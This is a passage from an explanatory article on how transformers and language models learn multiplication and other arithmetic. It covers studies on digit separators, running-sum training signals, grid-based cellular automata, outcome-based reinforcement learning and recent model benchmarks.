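The study did not examine the networks' mechanisms, so the two groups may not correspond to two algorithms. The split is clearer in another experiment, where networks turned English statements into questions. The general rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, so "The dog that can swim does bark" becomes "Does the dog that can swim bark?" A simpler heuristic moves the first auxiliary, which gives "Can the dog that swim does bark?" All the question examples in training fitted both rules.

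The structure of the other training sentences could favor one rule or the other. When 90 percent of them favored the general rule, most six-layer networks scored 100 percent on sentences that distinguish the two rules, but some scored 0. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70 percent, which suggests they followed neither rule consistently.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model, after they replaced its last layer with random weights and retrained it. But the groups differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the right format, so this result is weak evidence about general algorithms.

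The seed usually sets both the starting weights and the order of the training examples. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) separated their effects by combining three sets of starting weights with five data orders, and found that both affected performance on additions longer than those in training. Of ten networks trained with the same setup but different seeds, some added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, while others did much worse.

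Training several networks improves the chance that at least one generalizes. If 26 percent of seeds lead to a two-stage sorting network, a developer who trains five networks has a 78 percent chance of getting at least one. Identifying that network still requires either correct answers to longer problems or a reliable internal test.

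## How number formats, intermediate steps and rewards change what is learned

Developers can also change which solution a network learns by writing the problems differently, showing intermediate steps during training, or choosing what to reward. Multiplication is a good case for comparing these methods because transformers trained only on problems and answers often fail to multiply even four-digit numbers, but several quite different changes let them learn it.

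### Why the middle digits are hard

School multiplication works like column addition, except that each column contains products of digits. Write $a_i$ and $b_j$ for the digits of the two numbers, counting from zero at the ones, and $c_k$ for the carry into column $k$. Then

$$t_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad T_k = t_k + c_k,$$

with $c_0 = 0$. As in addition, the last digit of the running sum $T_k$ is the answer digit, and any digits before it form the next carry. For 47 × 36 = 1,692, the columns are as follows.

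| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Running sum | Answer digit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ones | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Tens | 7 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 45 | 4 | 49 | 9 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In 36 × 47 = 1,692, the tens digit of the answer depends on all four digits of the problem. Changing 47 to 48 gives 1,728, which alters three of the four answer digits. Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves 16 digit products. The thousands column adds four of them, and the carry into it depends on six more.

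The carries are also larger than in a sum of two numbers, where they never exceed 1. Bolton, Tilaye and Day give the example of 99 × 99 in *Close enough?* (2026), where the tens column totals 170 and carries 17. The first and last digits are much easier, because the ones digit depends on a single product and the leading digit mostly follows from the rough size of the two numbers.

### Matching familiar pieces of a calculation

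*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that language models multiply by recognizing familiar pieces of a calculation. In the first half of 2023, ChatGPT correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 55 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger problems.

Extra training did not remove the limit. The researchers trained GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, on about 1.8 million multiplications that each required at most nine products of single digits. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the same sizes but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out every step of the school method had the same result. They also kept training for 420,000 steps, at a cost of about $50,000, to see whether the model would generalize late, as in grokking, but it did not.

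To see where the correct answers came from, Dziri and colleagues described each calculation as a graph in which every intermediate value has links from the values that produce it. They then checked how often the training data contained the whole chain of calculation behind each value. The training data contained these chains much more often for problems the model got right than for problems it got wrong. The researchers concluded that the model matches pieces it has seen rather than combining steps systematically.

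This evidence is only a correlation, and the researchers had no access to the model's internal activity. A network that had learned the general steps imperfectly would probably also do better on common cases. The partly correct answers are easier to connect to a mechanism. Even when the product was wrong, models often got its last digit right, which depends only on the operands' last digits, or its first digit, which depends strongly on their first digits. Lindsey and colleagues later found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses separate pathways for the last digit and the rough size of the sum when it adds.

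Dziri and colleagues also argued that errors must accumulate. As with close carries in addition, the chance of getting every step right approaches zero as problems grow. But the argument sets no lower limit on the error rate per step. With an error rate of 1 percent per digit product, a model would get 85 percent of four-digit multiplications right and 2 percent of 20-digit ones. At one error in 100,000 digit products, it would get 99.6 percent of the 20-digit ones right.

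### Teaching the running sum

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compares a small transformer that fails to multiply four-digit numbers with one of the same design that succeeds. Both had two layers with four attention heads each and were trained on 80,800 problems. They produced the digits of the answer from right to left, the direction in which carries move.

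| Training | Products completely right |
| --- | --- |
| Answers only | less than 1% |
| Answers only, 12 layers with eight heads | about 1% |
| Written steps, gradually removed | 100% |
| Answers plus a signal for the running sum | 99% |

The network trained only on answers got about 81 percent of individual digits right. It learned the ones, tens and leading digits first, then the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits between the hundreds digit and the leading digit.

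The successful network first trained on text with the intermediate steps written out. For 12 × 34, the text would include 48, 360 and their total, 408. The researchers removed eight tokens of these steps after each pass through the data, until only the problem and the answer remained. As with the counters that Tsilivis and colleagues studied, the network had to carry out the missing steps internally.

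When Bai and colleagues changed one digit of an operand, this network's scores for the middle answer digits shifted as they should. In the failed network, the early operand digits had little effect on those scores. Probes also recovered the running sum much more accurately from the successful network.

The network's attention heads form a kind of tree. In the first layer, each head attends to one digit from each operand and stores information about the pair at the current position. In the second layer, heads collect pairs from those positions. The hundreds digit depends on the pairs $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$, along with pairs from the columns to the right for the carry. The first layer already stored $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$ at the position where $b_2$ was the input, so a second-layer head can retrieve both from there.

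A first-layer head stores a weighted sum of the two digits' representations. This sum identifies the pair but isn't their product, so a later step must multiply them. The researchers traced how the network brings the right digits together, but gave less detail on how it multiplies and carries. They also found that it represents digits on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, whereas the failed network's final states showed no obvious pattern.

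Their diagnosis is that ordinary training gets stuck in a solution without the necessary connections between distant digits. To test it, they trained a network on answers alone but added a penalty for not representing the running sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^h - T_k\right)^2.$$

Here $z_k^h$ is a linear readout's estimate of the running sum, taken from attention head $h$ in the second layer, $H = 2$ is the number of heads with such a readout, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Accuracy rose from less than 1 percent to 99 percent. Ordinary training had therefore failed to find a solution that the two-layer network could represent.

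The remedy requires the correct running sum for every training problem, so the developer must already know the algorithm. The failure may also be less general than the results from small networks suggest. Bai and colleagues cite a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95 percent accuracy with ordinary training. They take this as a sign that scale doesn't solve the problem, but 95 percent is far better than the small networks' 1 percent. All their test problems had four-digit operands, so even the perfect score isn't evidence that the network generalizes to numbers of other lengths.

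### Putting the digits on a grid

Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that multiplication does not inherently require connections between distant digits. A child multiplying on paper works with only a few neighboring digits at a time. Wei attributes the long distances to writing the problem as a single line of symbols and processing it with a network that has to relate all of them in a few layers.

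Wei's alternative uses binary numbers and a grid, where the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ starts with the product $a_i b_j$. At each step, values outside the first column move one row down and one column to the left, so products for the same binary place reach the same row of the first column. Meanwhile, each cell in the first column keeps its remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry down one row. The table shows the first column for 3 × 3 (11 × 11 in binary).

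| Step | Ones | Twos | Fours | Eights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The result has a one in the ones place and a one in the eights place, which makes 9.

Wei trained a neural cellular automaton, a small network that repeatedly applies the same rule to every cell and its immediate neighbors. It had 321 parameters and trained on operands of two to six bits. It then solved every test problem, with operands of up to 4,096 bits. The number of steps grew in proportion to the length of the operands.

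The grid makes this possible by limiting the local patterns the network has to get right, whatever the length of the numbers. A cell in the first column keeps at most 1, receives a carry of at most 1 and gets at most 1 from the neighboring column, so it never holds more than 3. He and Wu proved that when the set of local patterns is limited in this way, success on small inputs guarantees success on large ones.

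But Wei supplied much of the algorithm. The grid already contains every digit product, and each training example takes a grid from a random point in a correct calculation and shows its next state. After every step, the program rounds the cells to whole numbers, which removes small errors before they accumulate. The experiment shows that a network can learn one step of a known procedure well enough to repeat it thousands of times, but not that it can discover the procedure from problems and answers.

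The grid was not enough by itself either. Transformers and two other kinds of network learned to predict single steps on the same grid perfectly, but failed on sizes beyond training when they had to repeat those steps. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to attention weights that change with the size of the grid, and therefore blames the combination of layout and architecture. A carry may still need to cross the whole grid, but Wei doesn't count this as a long-range dependency because the carry moves one cell at a time, so part of the disagreement is about definitions.

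### A space before each digit

In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) made a much smaller change by putting a space between neighboring digits. They trained six-layer transformers on a million products of four-digit numbers, with no written steps and no extra signal. With the spaces, the best of three seeds got 89 percent of products completely right, and the others got 80 and 78 percent. Without the spaces, the network got 1 percent right.

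The networks with spaces learned the outer digits first and the two middle ones last, while the network without spaces never learned the middle ones. A transformer predicts each token from its state at the previous position. Without spaces, the position that predicts one digit must also represent the digit before it. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that a space helps by giving the network a position used only to predict the next digit.

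The network uses these positions for carries. In the middle layers, its states at the space before a digit form a ring, and the angle on the ring corresponds to the incoming carry. The researchers tested this with activation patching, using pairs of problems with different carries and, where possible, the same column sum $t_k$. For the thousands digit, they copied the state at the space from a problem with a carry of 5 into one with a carry of 10. When they did this after the fifth of the six layers, the digit changed to match the carry of 5 in 84 percent of cases.

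This is direct evidence that a network trained only on answers can learn to use an intermediate quantity from the school method. However, the copied state might hold the running sum $T_k$ instead of the carry, since the two differ only by $t_k$, which the experimenters kept the same. They propose testing pairs with different column sums to distinguish the two. The evidence is also weaker for some other columns. For the ten-thousands digit, the carry first appears at a neighboring space, and the researchers did not identify the attention heads that move it.

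Most of the remaining errors were off by one. Either a slightly wrong carry or a small mistake in the angle that represents the digit itself would produce such errors.

### Where the diagnoses conflict

The three explanations lead to different predictions.

| Study | Proposed cause of failure | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bai and colleagues | Training on answers doesn't connect distant digits | A signal for the running sum helps, and more layers alone do not |
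| Wei | The layout and the architecture don't match the task | A repeated local rule on a grid works at any length, and a transformer on a line of digits does not |
| Satariyan and colleagues | One position must both represent a digit and predict the next | A free position before each digit helps, whatever symbol fills it |

The result with spaces contradicts the strongest version of the first explanation, because the network learned the necessary connections through ordinary training on answers. The comparison isn't controlled, since Satariyan and colleagues used more layers, over ten times as many examples and a training set with more carries than random problems would have. But their network still failed without spaces, so the format seems to matter, although they trained that version only once.

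The other two studies conflict less with Wei, who accepts that transformers can learn to multiply numbers of one fixed length. Wei's main claim is about longer numbers, which neither study tested. Training a network on four-digit numbers written with spaces and testing it on five-digit ones would directly test Wei's prediction.

Another useful test would be to train the two-layer network of Bai and colleagues with spaces as the only aid. If it succeeded, a shortage of free positions would be a better explanation for its original failure than the training signal alone. Spaces could help for other reasons, though, such as giving the network extra positions for computation or making it easier to line up the columns. Satariyan and colleagues suggest testing this by putting spaces only in the operands or only in the answer, and by using a different symbol.

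### Rewards for the final answer

In all these experiments, researchers supplied the correct answer digits, the correct steps or both. Developers now also train language models with rewards that depend only on whether the final answer is right, leaving the model to find useful steps itself. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, proved that for a simple task, whether this kind of training works depends on the training problems.

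Each problem lists the links of two separate chains of $n$ nodes each and names a starting node. The model must find the last node of the chain that contains the starting node. With chains 3→7→1→5 and 2→8→4→6 and starting node 7, the answer is 5. The model writes one node at a time until it writes the last node of either chain, and it gets a reward if that node is the answer.

Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer such problems in one step for every chain length. A single layer is enough if the model can write intermediate nodes. But the reward doesn't depend on efficiency, so a model that moves back and forth along the correct chain for a long time still gets the reward if it reaches the right end.

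A simple example, in this task, is one whose starting node is close to the end of its chain. The main positive theorem concerns training sets in which a share $c$ of the problems start within a fixed distance of the end, while all the others start much farther away, at more than a fixed fraction of the chain's length. After a training time of order

$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2},$$

every step that the model writes moves forward along the chain with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, wherever the problem starts. The model therefore learns the direct method, although nothing in the reward favors it over wandering.

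The negative theorem covers training sets without simple examples, where every problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end. For any training time below $\varepsilon^2 e^{\kappa n}$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant independent of $n$, the model's output stays within $\varepsilon$ of its output before training, so the time needed to learn anything grows exponentially with the length of the chains.

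A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each step moves forward with probability $q$ and otherwise jumps somewhere random, after which both ends are equally likely. The chance of a reward from $d$ steps away is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}q^d$. The table shows how much this chance would rise if training increased $q$ from 0.80 to 0.81.

| Steps to the end | Chance of a reward at $q = 0.80$ | Increase, in percentage points |
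| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 82% | 0.8 |
| 20 | 50.6% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 50.0% | 0.0006 |

When the model starts far from the end of the chain, a small improvement barely changes its reward, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. The same improvement raises the reward noticeably when the model starts close to the end. Moving forward is the same step everywhere in the chain, so what the model learns near the end also works far from it.

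The proofs assume a one-layer transformer with simplified attention, in which only the attention weights change during training. They also assume the model starts with a slight preference for moving forward over moving backward. Ran-Milo and colleagues report similar results in experiments that relax most of these assumptions. But the chains in the test problems are as long as those in training, so the model learns to take more steps than before without having to read a larger problem.

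They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, on systems of equations in which some variables depend on others. A problem's difficulty measured how much reasoning it required, and every test problem had difficulty 15.

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
| --- | --- |
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model did much better after training on a range of easier problems than after training only on the kind used in the test. In another comparison, including simple examples still helped when the researchers kept the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems the same, so variety alone doesn't explain the improvement.

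The theorem allows $c = 1$, so training on only simple examples should be enough. In the experiments, however, language models trained on only very simple problems did not succeed on the hardest ones. A developer who can grade problems up to difficulty 10 might get a model that does well at difficulty 15, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for a real language model, and it is unclear how easy the training problems can be before the method fails.

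### Current models on larger problems

Results for current models depend on whether they must answer immediately, can write out steps or can use tools. Large models can do a fair amount without written steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested models on multiplying four-digit numbers this way. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6 percent right when the prompt included ten solved examples.

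Small models reach their limits sooner. Bolton and colleagues gave five of them nearly 17,000 multiplications to answer directly. Qwen3.5-2B got 67 percent right when the operands had one or two digits, and 27 percent when both had three. Its wrong answers were off by about 1 percent on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the right parity 93 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent by chance. The model therefore seems to get rough size and parity right more reliably than exact digits, as a mixture of imprecise features might. Models from the Llama and Gemma families did not show the parity pattern, and the noisy-carry formula that fitted addition errors did not fit the multiplication errors.

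The limits on multiplication with written steps have moved quickly. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) measures difficulty as the total number of digits times the number of nonzero digits. This is 4 × 4 = 16 for 47 × 36, and 64 for two four-digit numbers without zeros. When tested in April 2026, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 fell to 50 percent accuracy at a difficulty of about 69 or 70. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to 100 and began to fail only near 360, the difficulty of multiplying two ten-digit numbers with a couple of zeros between them. It also wrote at least ten times as much as the other models, so the gap may reflect the amount of working more than the quality of each step.

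In the same month, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reported that every model it tested failed on 15-digit multiplication. By the end of October, *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reported three commercial models that got every product right for operands of up to 20 digits. The test had 220 problems, 20 of each size, and included sums of up to 1,000 digits. Each model could write up to 32,768 tokens.

| Model | Right answers out of 220 |
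| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 207 |
| Five open-weight models | 149 to 199 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 121 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, answering at once | 23 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, with written steps | 3 |

The top three models made all their errors on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. The five open-weight models failed mostly because they ran out of tokens. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 single-digit multiplications, so 20 such problems take 8,000. If a model used this method and got all 20 right, its error rate per single-digit multiplication, after any corrections, was probably below one in 2,000. That is far lower than the accumulating errors of 2023 suggested, but 20 problems are too few to rule out an occasional wrong answer.

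A model that can run code avoids the problem, because an ordinary program does the arithmetic exactly. The model's success then shows only that it chose the right operation and copied the numbers correctly.

Mohsenvand's own system lies between written steps and tools. Qwen3.5-0.8B, with a little extra training, works on a digital sheet of paper. It sees three cells at a time and outputs a digit, a carry or borrow, and the next operation. Ordinary code lays out the problem and moves the view. The model is right on all 2,446 views that can occur, so the system is right on numbers of any length, provided that the code is correct. It solved all 220 problems.

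A companion theorem shows why no such check exists for ordinary written steps. If each step can also depend on earlier steps, then for any finite set of tests, some model passes them all but fails on a longer problem. The proof adds an attention head that pushes the model toward a wrong answer. The push grows with the length of the text but is too weak to change any answer at the tested lengths. The models with and without this head differ in the same way as plus and quus. Real models may not contain such a head, but testing their answers can't rule one out.

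### What written steps show about the mechanism

Written steps turn a large problem into many small ones. A model that multiplies 20-digit numbers this way might still use a heuristic bundle for each small product or sum, while the text records the intermediate results and the order of the steps. Success shows that the model can follow a general procedure in writing up to the tested size, but its layers may be unable to carry out that procedure without the text.

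Intermediate steps have to be small enough for the network to carry out. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model that split multiplications such as 983 × 43 into simple products and usually got those right. The required format then had the model sum as many as nine numbers in a single step. It got none of the multi-digit multiplications right, although it could add two numbers almost perfectly.

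Conversely, failure on large problems doesn't show that a model lacks the procedure. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked language models for the first moves of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between towers. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, but the decline fitted a formula for small random errors that accumulate. The good fit doesn't prove that the models used a sound procedure, since a bundle of heuristics that fails on a small share of steps could produce a similar curve.

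A model's answer may not come from its written steps. Dziri and colleagues tested their GPT-3 model on multiplying four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size it had not trained on. When its answer was right, the written steps contained at least one mistake 82 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had memorized many of these answers. It may also have computed some of them internally, without relying on the written steps.

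Dalton tested more directly whether written carries matter, using versions of Olmo-3-7B saved at successive stages of training. Blocking attention to statements about carries changed later predictions more in the version trained with rewards for correct answers than in the earliest version. The other versions also gave more correct answers when they read the reward-trained version's working, so the text itself had become more useful. An intermediate version was about as sensitive to statements about carries as the reward-trained one, but its working was less useful, so a model can come to depend on its written steps without those steps getting better.
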